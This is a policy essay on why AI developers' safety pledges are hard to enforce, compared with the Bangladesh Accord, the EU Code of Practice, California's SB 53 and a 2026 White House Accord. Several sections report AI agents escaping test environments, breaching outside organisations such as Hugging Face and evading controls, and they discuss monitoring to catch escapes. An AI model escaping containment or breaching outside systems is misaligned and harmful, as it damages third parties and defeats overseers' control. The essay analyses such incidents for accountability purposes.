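On 20 August 2012 the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi was certified under SA8000, an international standard for decent and safe working conditions. Three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 workers. The following year, after an even deadlier disaster in Bangladesh, clothing brands signed the Bangladesh Accord with trade unions, which could enforce it through arbitration. Of the voluntary pledges in this history, it had the strongest enforcement, and no AI company has signed anything like it.

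### The certified factory in Karachi

Social Accountability International, a New York non-profit, owned the standard behind the certificate, and a related body, SAAS, accredited the certifiers. An Italian company, RINA, issued the certificate. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) report in *Factory cleared for safety before deaths* that two inspectors visited the factory that August and passed it. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which campaigns for garment workers, says a RINA subcontractor in Pakistan carried out the audit.

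Many of the dead were trapped behind locked exits. A Pakistani court concluded in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire after the owners refused to pay extortion money, but that doesn't explain why people couldn't get out.

The German discount chain KiK, a major buyer, had also relied on auditors. In a reply in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said an independent firm had audited the factory four times, until "no fire safety findings were left". Part of the problem may be what such audits look at. Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, describes an SA8000 audit as a check of policies, procedures and documents. A visit also covers only one day, so an auditor would not see a door that a manager locks the day after.

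The owners' lawyer then cited the certificate as proof that they had run the factory properly, according to a press article archived by News Sniffer. The victims' families had no contract with RINA and no role in the scheme, so they took their complaint to Italian prosecutors, who opened a criminal investigation. A German court rejected a claim against KiK in 2019 because the time limit had run out.

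### What the brands signed after Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Large cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back in. Auditors had visited some of the factories but had not assessed whether the building was sound.

Within three weeks, unions had a text ready for brands to sign. *Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety released* (2013), an announcement by IndustriALL, one of the two global unions behind the Accord, reported that at least 24 brands had signed by the day of the deadline. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* lists 40 brands, the two global unions and eight Bangladeshi unions as initial signatories, and reports 220 brands by July 2015.

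The Accord ran for five years. Its main terms were:

- Independent engineers inspected the factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and the Accord published their findings factory by factory.
- Each brand had to require its suppliers to make the repairs by set deadlines.
- Each brand had to negotiate prices or other terms that made the repairs financially feasible for the supplier.
- If a factory refused to take part, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
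- Brands and unions had equal votes on the steering committee, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could appeal its decisions on disputes to binding arbitration.

The third term is unusual because it made brands partly responsible for whether their suppliers could pay for safety work. Without such a term, a brand can easily order a supplier to install fire doors and keep paying prices too low to cover them.

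### The Alliance and the repair figures

Walmart, Gap, Target and other mostly North American companies objected to the legal exposure the Accord created and set up their own scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in July 2013. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that didn't cooperate. But the companies ran it through a board they chose. Unions had no equal part in governing it and could not take a member to arbitration.

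The approximate results at the end of each scheme's first five years look like this:

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | About 200 | Under 30 |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Share of identified hazards repaired | About 85% | About 93% |
| Factories excluded | More than 100 | Nearly 180 |
| Could unions enforce it? | Yes | No |

These are the schemes' own counts, and expelling factories can raise the reported repair rate. Suppose 100 factories have 10 hazards each and repair 800 of the 1,000, or 80%. If the scheme then expels 10 factories that have repaired nothing, the rate rises to 800 out of 900, or 89%, without any further repairs. The expelled factories may still be selling to other buyers.

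Even so, the Alliance got a similar share of repairs done without arbitration, which weakens the case that arbitration explains the Accord's success. The Alliance might have done less without competition from a stricter scheme and heavy public scrutiny. The two schemes also used similar engineering standards, and some factories supplied members of both. The figures can't separate these explanations, but they do show that inspection, publication and the threat of lost orders can together achieve a lot, whoever runs the scheme.

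### Two brands go to arbitration

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the unions IndustriALL and UNI Global Union used their right to complain in 2016, beginning a case against one global brand in July and against a second in October. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* says the cases were about whether the brands had fulfilled two of the duties above, to make suppliers meet the repair deadlines and to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable.

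In September 2017 the three arbitrators ruled that they could hear the claims. They also ordered that the brands' names stay confidential and scheduled a hearing in The Hague for March 2018.

The hearing never took place because both brands settled. The first did so in December 2017. The second signed on 17 January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their latest written arguments, according to Covington (2018), the unions' law firm. IndustriALL reported that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work on supply chains. In June both sides told the tribunal that the brands had met their obligations, and it closed the cases in July.

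UNI Global Union put the total from both brands at more than $2.3 million. That is hardly more than the second settlement alone, so either the first brand paid little in cash or the total omits most of what it paid. Spread over 150 factories, $2 million is about $13,000 each, which would cover little of the cost of sprinklers or stronger columns.

The sums were small for global brands, but the process got two companies to negotiate, sign and pay when they would probably have ignored a letter of complaint. Each case took more than a year to settle, while people went on working in the factories concerned. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* acknowledges that the unions depended on lawyers who worked for free. Because the parties settled, no tribunal ruled on what "financially feasible" required. Shoppers still don't know which brands were involved, so the cases added little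 to public evidence about any particular company.

### Criticisms of the Accord

Factory owners complained that they paid for most of the repairs while the brands took the credit. The complaint has some force, because the Accord required brands to make repairs affordable but not to pay for them directly. A brand could instead offer better prices, loans or joint investment. Supporters reply that the brands paid for the inspections. They add that the duty to make repairs affordable gave the unions grounds to act when suppliers couldn't pay, and both arbitrations relied on that duty.

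The Accord's second limit was its coverage, which extended to about 2.5 million of Bangladesh's roughly four million garment workers. It didn't cover factories that sold only to companies that hadn't signed, and many subcontractors went undetected. It also dealt only with fire and building safety, not wages. The narrower scope made compliance easier to inspect, though, and an agreement on every labour problem would probably have attracted fewer brands.

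The Accord also had to be renewed. When the first version expired in 2018, some brands did not sign its successor, and Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord's Dhaka office to close. After long negotiations, a new national body in which factory owners have a share of the votes took over the inspections in 2020. The brands and global unions signed another binding agreement in 2021 and later extended it to Pakistan, a decade after the Ali Enterprises fire. Renewal also let them improve the text. The 2018 version named the Permanent Court of Arbitration to administer disputes, which left less to argue about before a case could start.

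### Four things that made it enforceable

The arbitrations depended on four things. The unions had the right to complain because they had signed the agreement. The duties were specific enough for an arbitrator to tell whether a brand had broken them. The complaints went to a forum that the brands could not simply ignore. The remedy was an award that courts in most countries would enforce under an international treaty.

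AI pledges have at most one of the four:

| Pledge | Who can complain | Specific duties | Forum | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | Signatory unions | Repair deadlines, affordable terms, ending orders | Steering committee, then arbitration | Enforceable award |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody named | A few, such as safety reports | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nobody named | A framework by a set date, with thresholds chosen by the company | None | None |
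| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Nobody outside the company | Detailed, including when to pause | None | None |

The duty to pause in Anthropic's policy was at least as clear as a deadline for installing fire doors, but it did not last, because the company could change the policy on its own. A brand that regretted signing the Accord remained bound by the same text until 2018.

In an AI version of the Accord, several developers could sign an agreement with a group of universities, promising a named testing team 30 days with every new flagship model before release. If a developer released a model after only 10 days, the universities could take it to arbitration. The remedy would have to be much larger than in Bangladesh. If an early release were worth $10 million a day, a developer that skipped 20 days would gain $200 million, and would still be $150 million ahead after paying a $50 million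 award.

Arbitration might also be too slow, because the model in dispute could be obsolete after a year. The rules that governed the Bangladesh cases allow a tribunal to order temporary measures, such as holding off a release, but the tribunal would need to be in place before the dispute began. It is also unclear who would fill the unions' role. The unions had members inside the factories and decades of experience in bargaining with employers. The people a dangerous AI model might harm have no quite equivalent representative, though large customers, insurers or AI companies' own employees might represent some of them.

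### Suing over a broken promise

Without an agreement of this kind, someone who wants to enforce an American developer's pledge has to rely on general law, such as contract law. A contract requires each side to give or promise something, but a pledge on a company's website usually asks for nothing in return, and courts tend to read it as a statement of policy. Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA despite the privacy policy on its website, and in 2004 a federal court in Minnesota ruled that the policy, which the passengers had not claimed to have read, was not a contract.

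A court can sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. But suppose a developer promises to test its model for hacking ability, skips the test, and the model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers. The hospital probably never read the promise or acted on it. It might sue for negligence and could use the pledge as evidence of what a careful developer does, but it would not be enforcing the pledge itself. A user who did read the promise would also have to show a loss, and may have accepted terms of service that limit what she can claim.

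Companies could avoid most of these problems by drafting a real contract, as the brands did. Competing developers who agreed only among themselves to slow down would also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

Securities law protects investors, and settlements under it can be large. Massey Energy told investors that safety was a priority and published favourable accident rates. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, shareholders sued, claiming that those statements had been misleading. They later settled for $265 million, which compensated people who had bought the shares.

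To win a typical case of this kind, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement of fact that mattered to them, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Vague statements such as "we take safety seriously" rarely qualify. The law also gives listed companies some protection for forecasts and plans that carry proper warnings, though not in an initial public offering. Frank warnings also make it harder for investors to claim they were misled. For example, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a filing of 10 November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

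Breaking a safety promise also does not necessarily cause investors a loss. If a developer skips a safety test and releases a profitable model early, its shares may rise. Investors have a claim only if the breach later becomes known and the price falls, which may not happen until after an accident.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC seems better suited to the task because it can act against deceptive business practices without having to find a victim who signed an agreement. It has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive them. Its 2014 case against TRUSTe rested on one specific promise, to review sites every year.

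A developer that falsely claims to have tested a model would be fairly easy to pursue on this basis. Many pledges would be harder to pursue, because a company that "intends" to do something, or promises to "work toward" it, can say that it did intend to and tried. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. People choosing a chatbot may care whether it is safe for their children, but it's less obvious that they choose it because of how the developer guards its model weights.

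The penalties are also weaker than they look. In a first case, the FTC can usually get an order against further deception but not a fine, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling limited its power to recover consumers' money. Violating such an order can lead to a large penalty. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. Only the FTC can bring these cases, so enforcement depends on whether its leaders want to bring them.

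On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible "unfair or deceptive acts" and harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Two weeks later it sent both companies demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cited an unnamed source in reporting that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

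None of these reports says that the White House or Seoul pledges, or the companies' safety frameworks, are part of the inquiry. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies said with what they did, which could easily include their published safety promises. But the FTC could also look only at claims about products. When it confirmed the investigation, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

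### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general can enforce similar laws, and they moved faster. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled people about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. These cases mostly concern the chatbot's behavior toward its users.

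California's lawsuit of 16 November comes much closer to a case of a broken safety pledge. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. It says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue.

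OpenAI disputes these allegations. Its spokesman told the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state will probably have to show that particular statements were misleading. If it can't, it can still argue its claim that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which would not require OpenAI to have promised anything.

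California has a forum, possible remedies and the power to demand documents, although it complains that OpenAI has handed over very little. Unlike the Bangladesh unions, it has no written agreement in which the other party accepted specific duties towards it. It has to piece together OpenAI's promise from public statements and then persuade a court that those statements meant what they appeared to mean.

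To sue under the same unfair competition law in California, private groups must also have lost money or property. Four non-profits that sued five developers on 12 November say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a case about a health insurer. But the non-profits are asking for far more than the unions won. They want an order that stops the five companies from developing or deploying any model more capable than their current best.

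## Codes with a law behind them: the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord made their promises enforceable by contract, whereas the European Union and California have used legislation. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. California's SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety promises and makes it illegal to break them.

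### How the EU code relates to the AI Act

A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

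The Act describes these duties only briefly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to convince the Commission that it meets them.

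Signing the code doesn't give a company immunity. The Act reserves the formal presumption of compliance for companies that follow official European standards, so the code offers less protection than the presumption California considered in an early version of SB 813.

### What the safety chapter requires

The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure them. As set out by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the process goes roughly like this:

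1. The company writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy. The framework defines measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached.
2. It assesses the risks. It always has to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for other risks. Lighter tests take place during development, and a full assessment before release.
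3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If they aren't, it must not go ahead until it has reduced them.
4. It brings in qualified independent evaluators to run their own tests, unless an exception applies.
5. It sends the AI Office a model report with the results and its reasons for going ahead, normally by the day of release. It has to update the report when those reasons no longer hold.
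6. It reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days of learning that the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

This is much more demanding than the Seoul commitments. The code requires measurable levels, so vague thresholds of the kind Stelling and colleagues criticised would not comply. Companies still choose the levels, but they have to justify them to a regulator.

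A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. This second exemption is reasonable while few organisations can do the work, but it gives developers less reason to help create more evaluators. A company that goes without outside evaluation must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

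The code's deadline for model reports would have mattered in the dispute over Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it supplies an interim report first. Calling the release "experimental" probably wouldn't exempt it from the deadline, because the Act also covers models that companies give away.

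However, the report goes to the AI Office, not to the public. Under the code, companies are expected to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office would have had evidence on Gemini sooner, but users might still have had to wait for it.

### Who signed and who refused

The first list had 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28, but a copy of the page from September had only 21. Eight little-known companies, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, had disappeared from the list and one company had joined. The leading developers on the list all stayed. Neither the April nor the September list includes Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek.

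Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Going beyond the Act would be a serious fault, since a code for complying with a law shouldn't add new duties. But the Act's duties are so general that any detailed guide to them will contain things the Act doesn't mention.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes its statement that it "supports AI safety". The company considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach. It therefore has to show some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

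Refusing to sign the Code of Practice is a weak sign of how carefully a company tests its models. There is a little evidence that the companies that stayed out are more careless, because The Midas Project had named Meta and xAI among those that fell short of their Seoul promises. But it also named Mistral, which signed all three chapters, and xAI's objections were not to the safety rules.

### What the Commission can do

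The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists requests for information, access to models and model recalls among these powers. Models released before August 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model. This power matters because the AI Office will get most of its information from the companies.

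The Commission started with requests for information in August 2026. Fines normally take longer because the Commission has to gather evidence, send the company its preliminary findings and consider the reply before imposing one. A lack of fines in the first few months would therefore be weak evidence of how strict enforcement will be.

In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that companies were not forced, but the prospect of more scrutiny and larger fines puts some pressure on them to sign.

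### What a company saves by staying out

A company that stays out of the EU code must still satisfy the Commission in some other way, so it avoids only the difference in burden between the two routes, rather than the whole burden as it would under a purely voluntary scheme.

Suppose that following the safety chapter costs €20 million a year, and a careless developer would rather spend €5 million and save €15 million. If its turnover is €20 billion and the Commission would impose the maximum fine of €600 million, the saving is worth the risk only if the chance of a fine in any year is below 2.5%. If the likely fine is a tenth of the maximum, the chance has to be below 25%.

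The law therefore weakens self-selection only as far as the Commission can check what non-signatories do. This may be harder than checking signatories, whose reports follow a known format that makes missing parts easy to spot. Each non-signatory can invent its own method, and the AI Office has to work out whether that method is good enough.

Lighter scrutiny for signatories might also attract careless developers, who would sign because they expect fewer questions and then do the minimum. Something like this may have happened among Responsible Care's members. The AI Office could guard against this by examining randomly chosen signatories in depth.

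### How SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue over $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it.

The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models and governs the process. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and large developers must summarise their risk assessments in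 that report.

Under SB 53, a company can change its framework, but it has to publish any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The unexplained weakening that Stelling and colleagues found would now be illegal in California.

The EU and California systems differ in what they leave to the developer:

| | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must contain | Measurable risk levels and other detailed requirements | The company's approach to a list of topics |
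| Who sees it | The AI Office in full, the public in summary at most | The public, with redactions |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used it |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is much less strict than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the earlier bill would have required audits, created a dedicated regulatory board and banned the release of certain dangerous models. SB 53 instead provides what the paper calls "disclosure of intentions". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 itself after the technology industry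 lobbied them.

Critics and supporters disagree most about verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws while legislators don't yet know which rules would work. Brookings, another think tank, likes the regular updates, which it thinks work better than a single check.

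ARI seems to be right that the current law doesn't require anyone to inspect whether a developer follows its framework. The Carnegie report itself says that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, has since joined the state agency that receives reports under the law, so the Carnegie report may have some influence on how that system develops.

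### Incidents that nobody has to report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

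The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophe, but it covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and this counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

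California said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and a broader bill, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake in choosing SB 53.

A high reporting threshold may keep an important report from getting lost among thousands of trivial ones, but it can also exclude near misses, which are often the most useful reports. American nuclear operators share their near misses through INPO for this reason. An AI agent that escapes from a test environment and attacks another company without injuring anyone is a similar near miss.

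According to Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI itself proposed in August that SB 53 should also cover models in training and testing.

The public will learn little directly from the incident reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

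### Who can blow the whistle

Without routine inspections, reports from employees are one of the few ways the state can find out about a breach. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

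This protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. If a safety tester and a server engineer both report that their company skipped a promised test, SB 53 protects the tester but probably not the engineer.

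California's general whistleblower law might still protect the engineer, since breaking the framework is now illegal. But she would have to work that out before risking her job, and she may not know what the framework says. Making the framework legally binding does allow any employee to report a broken promise as a violation of the law, when before 2026 it would only have been a breach of company policy.

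### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and made it the company's first model rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's safety framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

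OpenAI replied that it had complied. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

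The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since the company's previous model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project also argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

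OpenAI's reading may be what its staff originally meant, but the timing is a problem. SB 53 requires a company to publish and explain significant changes to its framework. If a company can instead announce what an old sentence meant on the day it releases a model, it can get much of the effect of a change without admitting to one. A court would have to decide whether the company had interpreted its framework or changed it.

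The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling followed. The most important legal question is therefore still how a court would read an unclear promise that a company wrote itself. In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. If they did the same here, companies would have a strong reason to write clearly.

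When California did sue OpenAI, in November, it relied on older law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times higher, but it applies to failures to publish, report or follow a framework. The state's main complaint is that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly. This suggests that a law holding companies to their promises is less useful when a company does something dangerous that it never clearly promised to avoid.

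### Whether such laws reward vague promises

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. Because the company chooses the plan, the most common objection to such laws is that a developer can make violations less likely by promising less.

To illustrate the size of the incentive with invented numbers, suppose one developer makes 40 specific commitments in its framework, another makes 10, and each commitment has a 2% chance of being broken in a given year. The first developer has a 55% chance of at least one breach that year, and the second an 18% chance. If the state catches every breach and fines the company $1 million each time, the first would pay an average of $800,000 a year and the second $200,000.

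The more specific developer therefore pays $600,000 a year more on average, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million. The fine alone is a poor reason to write a vague framework. Lawsuits, bad publicity and demands on senior staff's time do more harm, and they also depend on how clearly a company has committed itself. Lawyers who review a framework before publication will probably advise replacing "will" with "may" wherever possible.

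Most of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded before SB 53 took effect were already vague, so the law isn't needed to explain the vagueness, although companies had known for about two months that it was coming. SB 53 does seem to have encouraged at least one company to separate its binding promises from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it dropped the promise to pause from the scaling policy. It gave other reasons for this change, and there is no evidence that SB 53 was among them.

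The EU code guards against vagueness better than SB 53 does. A signatory that leaves out measurable risk levels has failed to follow the code, so it can't reduce its exposure by writing less. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, which suggests one framework can satisfy both. If companies wrote a single framework to the EU's standard and published it in California, the public would get the detail that SB 53 doesn't clearly require.

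But companies could also write two versions of their safety framework. The AI Office receives its copy in confidence, while the California version has to be public and exposes the company to lawsuits from a state that has already sued OpenAI. A cautious company might give the AI Office its exact thresholds and publish a general description in California.

California may be able to remove the incentive to make vague promises without passing a new law. SB 53 already allows fines for failing to publish a framework that meets its requirements, and Singer and colleagues list the necessary level of detail among the choices the state still has to make. If the attorney general treated a framework with no usable threshold as a violation in itself, a vague promise would no longer be safer for a developer than a specific one.

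## The 2026 White House Accord and the outside auditors it calls for

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is one page long and, unlike SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, has no legal force. Its most important promise is that each company will have an outside auditor or evaluator check whether its safety controls work. The 2023 White House commitments called only for outside experts to help attack the models. Under the Accord, each company chooses its auditor and decides what the auditor may see.

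### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a large group of AI agents could hack. The agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face attack, including one about an Australian government website.

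An unqualified evaluator may cause an accident as well as write a poor report. Some incidents happened while outside organisations were testing agents. OpenAI describes one at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards to see what they could do in realistic conditions. In another, the testing company Irregular meant to keep the agents offline, but a configuration error let them reach the public internet.

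### The four layers

The Accord commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and have to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
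2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a company records everything its agents do and has an alarm that goes off when one of them contacts an unfamiliar server. The records and the alarm belong to the first layer. The internal team might stage a fake escape to test the alarm, and the outside auditor might later stage another without warning. If the alarm didn't go off, the board committee would hear about it and ask the managers when they planned to fix the alarm.

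This arrangement is sensible, and most of the companies probably needed it, because developers' frameworks had scored poorly on internal audit. The Accord is also more specific than the 2023 or Seoul commitments about who does what inside a company.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

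### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord does not specify who may act as an auditor, which standard the auditor should use, what access the company must give, whether anyone publishes the findings, or what the penalty is for a breach. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method.

A company could therefore keep the promise either by paying a consultancy to read its policies for a week and write a favourable letter, or by letting ten engineers work in its offices for six months and publish what they found. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes much the same objection and wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of their work. Her objection is correct, although her firm sells AI audits and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it would probably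 gain from such rules.

The phrase "operating as intended" is another weakness, because the company decides what it intends. If it intends to monitor only a tenth of its agents' actions and does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring is operating as intended.

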